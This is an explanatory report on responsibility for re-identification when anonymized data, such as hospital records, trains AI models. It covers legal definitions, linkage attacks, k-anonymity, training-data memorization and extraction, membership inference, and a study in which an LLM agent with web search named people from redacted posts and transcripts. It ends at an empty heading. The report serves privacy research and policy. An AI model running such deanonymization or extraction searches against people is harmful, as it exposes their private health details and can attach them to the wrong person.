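# Who is responsible when anonymized training data identifies people after a model is released

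## What does "anonymized" mean, and who handles the data before a model is released?

Anonymizing records about people means altering them so that nobody can tell whom they describe. Hospitals, insurers, statistical offices and biobanks (collections of tissue samples and health data for research) anonymize their data so they can share it, because most privacy law stops applying once nobody can identify the people in the data. Companies and universities that build artificial intelligence now want the same records. An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by running it on many examples and adjusting the parameters until it reproduces the patterns in them. A model that drafts clinical notes is trained on old ones, and the patients they describe have to trust that the notes no longer identify them.

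That trust can prove misplaced after the model is released. Someone may match a record stripped of identifying details to other facts about a person, or the model may output details it retained from a particular record. By then several parties have handled the data, and each can blame another. The hospital can blame the company that trained the model, the company can cite the hospital's assurance that the records were anonymous, and both can blame the user who typed the question. Much of this dispute depends on what people meant by "anonymous" and who was in a position to know that the records could still identify someone.

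### An invented example

In an invented case, a hospital group copies a year of discharge records. There are 200,000, each with the summary a doctor writes when a patient goes home. The group's data office deletes names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers. Every record keeps the patient's sex, year of birth, postal area, month of admission and diagnoses, along with the doctor's free text. Every record also carries a random code, and the hospital group keeps the list that matches codes to patients. A company receives the file, trains a model on it to write discharge notes, and puts the model on a public web page.

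Some months later, a man uses the page to ask for a sample note about a woman in her thirties with a certain rare illness, treated in the spring at the hospital in his town. The note mentions the illness, a night-time transfer between two wards and an earlier stay in a psychiatric unit. One of his colleagues has written online about the illness and the transfer, but she has told nobody at work about the psychiatric unit.

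Auxiliary information is anything an outsider knows or can look up about a person and uses to find their record. Here, it is what the man already knew about his colleague. Connecting the nameless record to her is re-identification, even though he didn't break into anything and may not have meant to find her. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar hypothetical, in which a public note generator returns text close to a real training note and the patient has left clues on social media. The paper classes this as a leak that needs no patient-specific prior information. That is a fair description of how the text gets out, but it fits the harm less well, since the man learns something about his colleague only because he knew enough to recognize her.

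### Identifiers and labels

A direct identifier, such as a name, street address or patient number, identifies a person by itself. An indirect identifier does so only in combination with other information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national privacy regulators, gives the example of a street camera image in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Many people in the picture wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog.

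How precisely a dataset records personal details matters as much as which details it includes. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cites estimates that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code single out about 0.04 percent of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and the five-digit ZIP code single out more than half.

Deleting names does not by itself make data anonymous. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example in its *Introduction to anonymisation* of a health authority that strips names and addresses from medical records but leaves rough treatment dates and places, the type of treatment and approximate ages. Those details may be enough for someone to work out who the patients are.

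Three labels describe what a holder has done about all this, and people use them loosely.

In pseudonymized data, codes replace identifiers, but someone can still turn the codes back into names. The ICO gives the example of a shop that studies loyalty-card purchases under made-up customer codes and keeps the real identities in a separate database. The invented discharge file is also pseudonymized, because the hospital group kept the list. In the UK and the EU, pseudonymized data remain personal data (information about an identified or identifiable person), at least for whoever can reverse the codes.

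Anonymized data have been altered so that nobody can identify the people in them by means reasonably likely to be used. This wording comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the UK has kept in its own version. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) asks that the likelihood of identification be insignificant in practice, not zero. Totals and averages can often meet this standard. It is much harder to meet for files with one detailed row per person, especially discharge summaries, which are among the most detailed records.

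"De-identified" is a term from the privacy rules under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A hospital can de-identify data in two ways. Under Safe Harbor, it removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training documents that the risk of identification by an anticipated recipient is "very small". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets no numerical threshold for that phrase. The invented file would need Expert Determination because it gives months of admission, and Safe Harbor permits no date more specific than the year. HHS acknowledges that data de-identified by either method retain some risk of identification.

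The meaning of "de-identified" depends on which law applies. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig's comparison of US and EU law shows that US statutes use different tests, so a school releasing student records must meet a different test from a hospital. The ICO discourages the word altogether because UK law doesn't define it, and the EDPB tells organizations not to use it, or "anonymous", for data in which people are still identifiable. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) point out in *You Still See Me* that AI development needs a great deal of data and that legal duties shrink as data become less identifiable, which gives organizations a reason to keep their data outside the law's scope. So a company may describe training data as anonymized when it has only removed the names.

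### One file, two legal answers

If the hospital group in the example is in Ohio, its records can carry the random code and still count as de-identified. HIPAA lets a hospital code de-identified records so that it can find the patients again, as long as it doesn't derive the code from information about them and keeps the key to itself. Once the expert has signed off, the file is no longer protected health information. The privacy rules then don't limit who uses or shares it, and the hospital group doesn't need to ask the company to sign anything.

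If the same hospital group were in Lyon, the code would matter a great deal, because the group can use it to identify patients. The file is therefore still personal data in the group's hands, and the GDPR governs what the group does with it. Whether the company also holds personal data depends on the company's own position. The EDPB considers a hospital that sends patient excerpts, not identifying in themselves, to an independent research institute, and concludes that the institute's own position decides whether it holds personal data. If the recipient were a contractor working on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's position would decide the question for both. A recipient that is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone able to identify the patients also holds personal data.

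Under EU law, whether data is anonymous depends on both the data and who holds it, so the same file can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. Under HIPAA, a file counts as de-identified once a hospital has processed it in an approved way, and it normally keeps that status wherever it goes. If a hospital re-identifies a record, that record becomes protected again.

The EU side of this comparison is not yet settled. The EDPB's text is a draft that was open for public comment until October 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026). In the same month, the member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR. They want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

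### Who holds what

The custodian, here the hospital group, collects the records and shares them. Someone removes the identifiers before the records reach the developer, who trains the model and decides how to release it. The deployer puts the trained model to use, and may be a hospital that gives it to its doctors or a company that runs it as a service. After the deployer come the users and anyone who might recognize a patient.

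| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Names, full records, the key to the codes | Which records leave, in what detail and on what terms |
| Remover of identifiers (custodian's staff, a contractor or an outside expert) | The original text and the likely ways to identify someone in it | What to delete, blur or keep |
| Developer | The stripped records, the training method, the parameters | Training, leak tests, the form of release |
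| Deployer | Who uses the model and for what; often little about the training data | Access, logs, filters, any further training on its own records |
| User | The prompt and the output | What to ask and what to do with the answer |
| Possible re-identifier | Something about the patient | Whether to search, and whether to tell anyone |

The developer can check whether an output copies a training record, but it does not know whose record it is. The custodian could identify the person if someone showed it the output. The man at the web page can do neither, and his recognition might be mistaken. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that language models sometimes produce text nearly identical to a document they never trained on, so only a comparison with the training data can show that a record leaked.

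One organization can also have several of these roles. The invented company is both developer and deployer. A hospital that buys a model and fine-tunes it (continues its training) on its own patients' notes is custodian and deployer, and takes part in development too.

The last row of the table covers a wide range of people. The EDPB lists rogue employees, neighbors, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals among them. The EDPB also warns against assuming that someone without a motive will not identify a patient, since identification can happen by accident. An American expert has the narrower task of judging what the anticipated recipient of the file could do.

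### Releasing the data, releasing the model

In the invented case, the hospital group releases a data set to the company, and the company releases a model to the public. Anyone who receives a data set can sort it, search it and compare it row by row with any other file for as long as they keep a copy. People who receive only the model don't get the rows, so they can see a patient's details only if the model retained them and a prompt draws them out.

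Data and models can be released separately. A custodian may let a developer train a model inside a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where researchers analyze records without taking copies away, and then allow the finished model to leave. Because the records stay inside, the model is the only thing that could carry a patient's details out.

How many people can use a model depends on how it is released. An institution can keep it inside its own systems, where only staff can query it, but a hospital may have fine-tuned its local copy on notes that still contain names. Tonekaboni and colleagues imagine a doctor who, while writing up one patient, accepts an automatic completion that puts another patient's name and phone number into the chart.

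A company can also offer the model as a service, through a web page or an API. The operator then handles every prompt and can limit how many questions a person asks, keep logs, filter the answers or switch the model off. Filters don't remove memorized text from the model's parameters, though, and a persistent user may find a way around them.

When a developer publishes open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, query the model without limit on their own machines, train it further and pass it on. The developer does not see this use and cannot recall the copies.

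### Five ways it goes wrong

An event like the invented one can result from any of five failures, or from several at once. They should be considered separately because different parties could have prevented them.

1. Identifiers stayed in the records. Emptying a column of names is easy, while a doctor's prose can hide a name anywhere. HIPAA's list of identifiers covers free text too, but only where the identifier is recognizable, and HHS gives the entry "5/97" as one that might be a date or a ratio. If the data office missed a name in a summary and the model repeated it, the man at the web page would have needed no auxiliary information at all. The remover had the best chance to catch this, though the developer had the text as well.

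2. The identifiers were gone, but a combination was unique. Take two sexes, 90 birth years, 12 months of admission and 20 postal areas, and there are 43,200 possible combinations for 200,000 records. Spread evenly, that is fewer than five records to each. An illness that affects one patient in a thousand appears in 200 records, and nearly every one of those patients is then the only person in the file with that illness and that combination. The custodian chose how much detail to keep.

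3. The model memorized. Memorization is the retention of details from particular training records, as opposed to general patterns. A model that had learned only how such illnesses usually run would have written a plausible note about nobody. Training is in the developer's hands, and so are the tests it could run before release.

4. Controls in use were weak. The web page was open to everyone, and nothing compared its output with the training notes before showing it. The same model behind a hospital's login would have put the note in front of fewer people, with a log of who saw it. These choices belong to the deployer, except that a developer who publishes open weights has made most of them for everybody.

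5. New auxiliary information appeared later. Suppose the colleague wrote about her illness a year after the hospital group shared the file. When the expert assessed it, nothing public pointed to her, and the assessment may have been sound. The EDPB's position is that anonymous data can become personal data again in this way, with the controller (the party that decides why and how to use them) accountable from then on, and it recommends checking periodically. Some US experts put an expiry date on their certificates, but HHS adds that a lapsed certificate does not mean the data already handed out have become insufficiently protected.

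## How are people identified in records that carry no names?

Identifying the person in a nameless record usually requires matching it to a second source, such as a voter list, a professional profile or a news report, that shows the same indirect identifiers next to a name. Researchers call this linkage, and each source can look harmless by itself.

Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, carried out the best-known linkage in 1997. The Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for state employees, held hospital data on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. Believing the data to be anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The records had no names but included ZIP codes, birth dates and sex alongside the diagnoses. As Sweeney recounts in *k-Anonymity* (2002), she paid twenty dollars for the voter list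 of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which listed the same three details with names and addresses. William Weld, the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code.

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that 87 percent of the US population, or 216 million people, probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The share fell to 53 percent with town instead of ZIP code, and to 18 percent with county. Golle repeated the ZIP code calculation on 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63 percent. These are the shares of people who could be singled out by someone with a complete list of the population, which hardly anyone has.

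### Counting the patients who match

Suppose another discharge file also holds 200,000 records, one per patient, but covers ten years of admissions. Each record gives the year of birth, the sex and the month of admission. With 80 birth years, 2 sexes and 120 months, there are 19,200 combinations, so about 10 patients share each one. Suppose the records also give a diagnosis that one patient in 500 has. The expected number of other patients who match on all four details is about 10 divided by 500, or 0.02.

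Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give a formula for the probability that a person's details are unique in a dataset. If a randomly chosen person has a given set of details with probability p, the chance that someone with those details is the only one among n people is (1 − p)^(n − 1). Here p is 1 in 9.6 million and n is 200,000, so there is about a 98 percent chance that the patient is unique in the file.

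Multiplying the frequencies assumes independence, meaning that patients are spread evenly over the combinations and the diagnosis is equally common at every age, in both sexes and in every month. Real illnesses are not spread this evenly. If this one occurred only in women born within a certain 20-year span, all the cases would fall into an eighth of the combinations. The expected number of others would rise to about 0.17, and the chance of being unique would drop to about 85 percent. But a patient who is unusually young for her illness is easier to single out than average. Even without assuming independence, most of these patients would not be hard to find.

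Coarser details protect the patient more. If the hospital gave only the year of admission, the patient would still have about a 78 percent chance of being unique. If it also replaced the year of birth with the decade, the expected number of other patients with the same details would be 2.5, and the chance of being unique would fall to about 8 percent. The file would then be of little use to a researcher who studies seasonal illness or the age at which a disease begins.

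These figures apply to someone who already knows that the patient is in the file, as a colleague might. A stranger who doesn't know which hospital treated her also has to consider patients at other hospitals. If the file held a tenth of comparable admissions in the region, n would be 2 million, and the chance that her details were unique would fall to about 81 percent. The stranger's match would still be right about 90 percent of the time, because when two people fit, a guess between them is right half the time.

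### How sure can anyone be of a match?

Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that the voter list alone did not identify Weld's medical record. The list had 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000 people, so somebody missing from it could have shared Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, puts the chance that nobody did at 62 to 66 percent. He concludes that publicity identified the governor. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, television stations replayed the fall, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests, the diagnosis and his discharge the next day. Anyone who had followed the news could have picked out his record without a voter list.

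Barth-Jones generalizes this into an objection he calls the myth of the perfect population register. To be certain of a match, a searcher must rule out everyone else who might fit, which takes a complete and correct list of the population. Real lists fall short because people move, lists contain mistakes, and some people are on no list.

Rocher and colleagues answer that a searcher doesn't need certainty if they can calculate the odds of a correct match. They built a statistical model that learns from a small sample of records how rare a combination of details is in the whole population, and they tested it on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data. When the model rated a person more than 95 percent likely to be unique, it was wrong less than 7 percent of the time on average. For Weld, it gave a 58 percent chance that he was unique and a 77 percent chance that Sweeney's match was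 correct. Barth-Jones's figure is lower mainly because he treats a match as wrong whenever somebody else also fits. He also counts all the men of Weld's age in the ZIP code, including the registered voters whom the list had already ruled out. Rocher and colleagues estimate that the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8 percent if the hospital data had also shown that Weld had five children.

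They also estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98 percent of people in Massachusetts unique. This undercuts a common defense of partial releases, in which an organization publishes, for example, one percent of its records and argues that any match might be someone else. But the estimate assumes the searcher has all 15 details right, so Barth-Jones's doubts about outdated and faulty lists fully apply here.

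A practical test also supports Barth-Jones. In 2011 a US government team took about 15,000 hospital records that met the Safe Harbor standard and tried to match them against an expensive commercial database. The hospital system checked the suspected matches and confirmed two, or 0.013 percent of the records. Safe Harbor removes the month of admission and the full date of birth, the details that identified people in the examples above. The test is weaker evidence about the risk from someone who knows the patient. Rocher and Morley note in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that in 2026 the *Guardian* newspaper used two easily known facts to correctly identify a volunteer in leaked data from the research resource UK Biobank.

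### Hiding people in groups

Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a defense against linkage. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers in it appears in at least k records. The technical literature calls the set of linkable attributes a quasi-identifier. If k is 5, someone who looks up a neighbor's age, sex and postcode will find at least five records that fit equally well. The custodian achieves this by making values less precise, such as reducing a birth date to a year, or by deleting them.

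Whether a table passes depends on its smallest group, and the size of that group depends on which attributes the custodian counts as indirect identifiers. In the hospital file, grouping patients by birth decade, sex and year of admission puts an average of 1,250 in each group. If diagnosis counts too, the average for a one-in-500 illness is 2.5. A diagnosis is sensitive information, but anyone who has heard about a patient's illness can also use it to find the record.

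K-anonymity prevents someone from picking out one person's record, but it can still reveal sensitive information about that person. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues, illustrates this with an invented hospital table in which every patient shares age range, area and nationality with at least three others. Alice sees an ambulance take away her neighbor Bob, who is 31. Four records in the table fit him, and all four patients have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his. The paper estimates that in a table of 60,000 records in groups of five, with three evenly spread diagnoses, about one group in 81 would share a single diagnosis, exposing roughly 740 people.

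Outside knowledge can have the same effect in a mixed group. If the records that fit a patient show either a viral infection or heart disease, and Alice knows that heart disease is very unlikely for that patient, she can infer that the patient probably has a viral infection. Machanavajjhala and colleagues therefore propose a stricter rule, ℓ-diversity, which requires each group to contain well-spread values of the sensitive attribute.

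Both rules leave the data holder to decide what an outsider could look up. Sweeney explicitly assumes that the holder can identify which attributes also appear in external sources. She grants that a holder cannot always know what each recipient knows, and she looks to policies and contracts to cover the gap. The assumption is reasonable for a table with six columns, but not for a record that contains hundreds of facts about someone's life.

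### Records with too many details to blur

In 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The company said it had removed all identifying information. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99 percent of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68 percent, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. By matching the records with reviews on the Internet Movie Database, a public film site, they found the Netflix records of known users, which included apparent signs of their politics.

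A combination of ratings can identify a subscriber, though a single rating cannot, because hundreds of subscribers may have rated the same film. Ratings of rare films narrow the search more than ratings of popular ones. Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude that a custodian cannot sort the columns in advance into identifying and sensitive ones, because whatever a searcher knows about a subscriber can identify that subscriber. Making every column less precise until groups of subscribers look alike would leave the data too vague to be worth publishing.

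The same is true of movement data. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, single out 95 percent of people in mobile phone data, a result cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). This share falls only slowly as more people are added to the data. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reports that three points single out 98 percent of 100,000 people and 93 percent of a million. The share also depends on how people use their phones, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* gives a lower figure of nearly 75 percent for four points in Shenzhen, China. Linking a unique record to a name still requires finding out where the named person was at four moments.

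A discharge summary is more like a rating history than a census table, because it can include many details particular to one patient, such as a job, a fall on holiday, a daughter who visits on Sundays and the order in which three illnesses appeared. For a long time, patients were somewhat harder to identify from these summaries because linkage software needed columns to match, so a person had to read the prose.

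### When language models do the searching

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, make it easy to extract information from prose. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could identify patients from their medical notes. They took 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital and used standard software to remove the identifiers on the HIPAA list. They then trained a small language model to infer six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, neighborhood, type of insurance and local income level, and the year and month of the note. Finally, they found the patients who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

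At best, this search found the right patient 0.34 percent of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common value for each fact. The risk is small for any one patient, but it would amount to roughly 170 people in a widely used public collection of intensive-care and emergency records. The searcher had an unrealistic advantage in holding a complete list of the hospital's patients, but was limited by not using outside information, such as social media posts, to narrow the field. Jiang and colleagues also tested the diagnosis alone. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a model predicting a patient's neighborhood scored 58.6 from the diagnosis, 78.4 from the de-identified note and 82.8 from the note with its identifiers intact. Removing the identifiers only slightly reduced the model's ability to predict where a patient lived.

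Lermen and colleagues tested whether LLMs could identify people by name from anonymous text. To check the answers, the researchers needed to know who each person was, which is hard with people who hide their identity well. They therefore collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the users' material, then gave an LLM agent with web search a description of each person. The agent could name someone or decline to answer.

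It named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 percent. It also named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision, the share of answers that were right, was 90 percent. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers ran the same kind of search on two small groups from Reddit, and then on people whose identities they did not know in advance.

| People the agent searched for | How the team checked the answer | Correct | Precision |
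|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | LinkedIn links in their own profiles | 226 (67%) | 90% |
| 25 academics on Reddit | Usernames that showed their real names | 13 (52%) | 72% |
| 36 users of a Reddit career forum | LinkedIn links they had posted | 9 (25%) | 90% |
| 33 scientists in the Anthropic transcripts | By hand, against published work | 9 (27%) | 82% |

The transcripts in the last row are closest to this report's subject because an organization had prepared them for release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an AI system interview 125 scientists about how they use AI and published the conversations with parts redacted to protect the participants. A scientist who describes a past project may be describing a paper with her name on it. Tianshi Li had already identified 6 scientists from 24 of the transcripts. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on the 33 transcripts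 in which scientists talked about past research. The agent proposed 11 names, and the team rejected two because the transcript contradicted the scientist's academic profile. In the other 22 cases the agent declined or refused.

The nine identifications are the team's own judgment, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully verify them, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers. The 27 percent rate does not describe the whole set, since the team chose the scientists who had said the most about their work. The nine would be 7 percent of all 125 scientists, and the file's publisher had taken steps to protect them.

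To compare LLMs with older methods, the team ran a larger test, searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those of 987 people with LinkedIn profiles, again after removing direct identifiers. At 99 percent precision, an adaptation of the Netflix method found the accounts of 0.1 percent of the 987 people, or one person, while the LLM-based system found 45.1 percent, or about 445 people. A plain similarity search found 4.4 percent. Most of the gain came from having a model compare the most likely candidates and reject doubtful ones.

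The gain shrinks when people reveal less. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in different forums, the system found only 2.8 percent of them at 99 percent precision. At 90 percent precision it found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their success rates are probably too high for the general public, because people who post LinkedIn links have not tried hard to stay hidden, and deleting the links doesn't make their other posts discreet. They argue that the error rate should carry over better, since a cautious system has no reason to make more false guesses about other people. That argument is weaker when the right person is often missing from the pool, whereas everyone in the LinkedIn test had an account to find. For a separate Reddit test, the team calculated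 that if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, a system held to 90 percent precision would still find about 9 percent of the users who had a match. The team also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the Hacker News posts during training, though it found that giving the model more time to reason improved the results.

Lermen and colleagues stress that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would. Even with these caveats, the drop in cost is hard to dismiss, because a search that took an investigator hours now costs a few dollars. It is still uncertain how well the method works on hospital records. Lermen and colleagues cite 2024 work in which older LLMs did badly at identifying people in anonymized court decisions. Patients also write less about their admissions than programmers write about their jobs, though the method needs little adjustment for patients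 who do write about them.

### Whose failure is it when the search gets cheaper?

Anonymization that was adequate on the day of release can fail even if no new fact about a patient becomes public. Suppose an expert judged in 2015 that a file of discharge summaries carried a very small risk of identifying anyone. One patient had already posted about her illness online, but finding her would have taken days of reading, and the expert could reasonably assume that nobody would do that for one stranger. Lermen and colleagues paid one to four dollars a search. If those prices carried over to hospital records, looking for all 400 patients with the one-in-500 diagnosis would now cost between $400 and $1,600.

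It would be unfair to blame the expert of 2015 for that, or the custodian who relied on the assessment. A custodian who sends out the same file in 2026 is in a different position, and so is a developer who trains a new model on an old copy of it, because both can read the same studies and repeat the test first. The EU standard already supports this distinction, since it depends on which means are reasonably likely to be used, and people are more likely to run a search as it gets cheaper. The person who runs the search remains responsible for it, and in the UK may be committing an offense, but a custodian can no longer assume that only determined investigators will try. A search can also name the wrong person. One in ten of the names in the Hacker News experiment belonged to somebody else, and a patient's diagnosis could be linked to a stranger in the same way.

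Rocher and colleagues criticize what they call the release-and-forget model, in which a custodian strips identifying details from a file, hands it over and has no further part in what happens to it. Sweeney's contracts would have kept the custodian involved, for example by obliging recipients to delete the file if it fails a new assessment. Without such a term, the custodian can't reverse the release. A custodian who keeps the records in a secure data environment can tighten access as soon as the assessment changes, but a developer may long since have taken out a model trained there.

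## How does a trained model come to reveal the records it learned from?

A model that leaves a secure data environment consists of parameters, often billions of them, not rows that anyone could match against a voter list. No single parameter corresponds to a patient, but the model may still reproduce a passage from one patient's discharge summary, partly because of how developers train language models.

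### Learning to predict the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, software gives the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. A probability of 1 percent gives a loss of about 4.6, and 50 percent gives about 0.7. Finally, the software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

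Most of a model's improvement during training comes from learning general patterns. A model that has learned that "pain" often follows "chest" predicts better on every cardiac note. But no general pattern predicts a sentence recording that one patient moved between two particular wards at night, so training can lower the loss on that sentence only by storing something about it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that a model that memorized the right continuation of every passage would be the best possible solution to the training task.

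A model's chance of reproducing a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, so modest increases in those probabilities can lead to a leak. A 50-token passage is roughly three lines of a discharge summary. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 50 percent, it will write out the whole passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 90 percent, it will do so about once in 200 attempts, and at 98 percent, more than once in three.

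### Why some records stay and others fade

A model can memorize only a limited amount of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns, so anything the models retained had to be memorized. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, no matter how much data the researchers added. On real text, once the data exceeded this capacity, the models kept less about individual examples and relied more on general patterns.

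At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text came to about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. If each of the hospital group's 200,000 summaries has 3,000 characters, the whole file comes to 0.6 gigabytes, which would fit in the model. Training may not fill the available room, and the rate comes from models with at most about 20 million parameters. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a small medical file is protected in the way that the average web page is protected by the volume of other text in training.

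Repetition strongly affects which texts a model retains. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial biographies, book passages and other texts into a large collection of web pages, choosing at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Models trained on this data retained more of the texts that appeared more often. They retained less when the same texts were mixed into 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, so a text's frequency relative to the rest of the data matters too. A model with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies to retain a text than one with 1 billion. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) tested models trained to fill gaps in a text and found that verbatim recovery grew roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions.

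The point in training at which the texts appear also affects how much the model retains. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had lost them, because later adjustments overwrote what earlier ones had stored. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

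A discharge file can repeat one patient's history without anyone noticing. A woman with a rare chronic illness may go into hospital eight times in a year, and a hurried doctor may paste her history from one summary into the next. Software that deletes exact duplicates would keep all eight summaries, since each differs somewhere. Her history is also unusual, so general patterns predict it poorly. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that rare records may be especially exposed to memorization and extraction. A custodian who counts the patients matching her age and diagnosis would not see that her history occurs eight times.

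Fine-tuning on a small collection combines several of these risks because the model sees the records last, often several times, and they make up a large share of the data at that stage. *FictionalQA* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on invented documents they could not have seen before. The models quickly learned to reproduce the last 50 tokens of these documents exactly, but almost never did so for similar documents left out of training.

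Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from earlier training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models reproduced between 2.5 and more than 15 times as much of the tested books as the original chat model. For 51 of the 81 books, the fine-tuning data consisted only of novels by Haruki Murakami, so the text of other authors must have come from earlier training. Because the measure counts matching runs of only five words, some matches will be coincidental. Even so, a hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model could lead it to reproduce passages from the developer's training data, and neither party would find the problem by testing only its own data.

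Fine-tuning a public base model can also expose the fine-tuning data. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a way to recover text from narrow fine-tuning data by comparing the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its base model assign to each word. This requires access to both sets of probabilities, which anyone can get when both models are open-weight.

### Four kinds of leakage

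Researchers separate four kinds of leakage according to what a searcher must already have and what the searcher can learn.

| Kind of leakage | What the searcher needs | What the searcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Access to the model | Verbatim or nearly verbatim training text, often about a person the searcher did not choose |
| Membership inference | The record in question, or a large part of it | Whether the record was in the training data |
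| Attribute inference | Some facts about a person | A missing fact, such as a diagnosis |
| Reconstruction | Anything from a general prompt to part of a record | A whole record or a close likeness of it, possibly with errors |

Extraction requires the least prior knowledge because, as *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes, it requires only the ability to query the model, whereas membership inference requires the target record. Researchers often measure extraction by prompting a model with the true beginning of a training document and checking whether it produces the rest. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls this discoverable memorization, and reserves "extractable" for text that someone can obtain without access to the training data. A ward clerk who has the first half of an old summary could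 run the prompting test, but someone who has only the model's web page could not.

Membership inference tests whether a known record was in a model's training data. It works because a model tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data than to comparable text from elsewhere. The searcher already has the record, but its presence in the training data can reveal something new. With the hospital group's file, a successful test shows only that a woman was in hospital that year, which her neighbors may know anyway. But suppose a clinic trains a model only on patients with HIV, and an insurer holds a woman's routine blood results, which don't mention the virus. If the insurer can establish that those results were in the training data, it has learned her diagnosis. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe the same problem with a tissue slide from a known patient and a model trained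 on a breast cancer cohort. They add that membership may mean only that doctors evaluated someone for the condition. Membership would also tell the insurer less if the cohort included healthy people for comparison.

How well membership inference works depends heavily on the training data. Wei and colleagues tested four methods on their largest model, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.57 for biographies that had appeared once in the training data, 0.69 for those that had appeared four times and 0.90 for sixteen. So the test is little better than guessing for a record that appears once in a huge collection, and Morris and colleagues predict the same for an average example in most current language models. With small training sets, however, they sometimes identified members with a score of 0.97 even though they could extract nothing. Failed extraction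 therefore doesn't rule out membership inference, which matters most for small, single-disease collections, where membership reveals the most.

In attribute inference, the searcher gives the model known facts about a person and uses it to fill in a missing one. The *Hubble* study tested this with artificial biographies that listed attributes such as birthplace, university, birthday and email address. When the researchers supplied most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the missing item with nearly 100 percent accuracy, even if the biography had appeared only 16 times in the training data. Accuracy was much lower when they supplied only the name. Removing names from hospital records blocks queries by name, but somebody who knows a patient's illness, age and month of admission can use those details instead. Searchers who already know more about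 a patient are more likely to succeed. They have less left to learn, but the missing fact may be the one the patient kept private.

Reconstruction rebuilds a record, though not necessarily exactly. An older form, model inversion, can recover a blurred but recognizable face from a face-recognition system. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of an image generator that produces a near-copy of a real patient's scan in response to a general request for a brain scan.

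### What general language models have released

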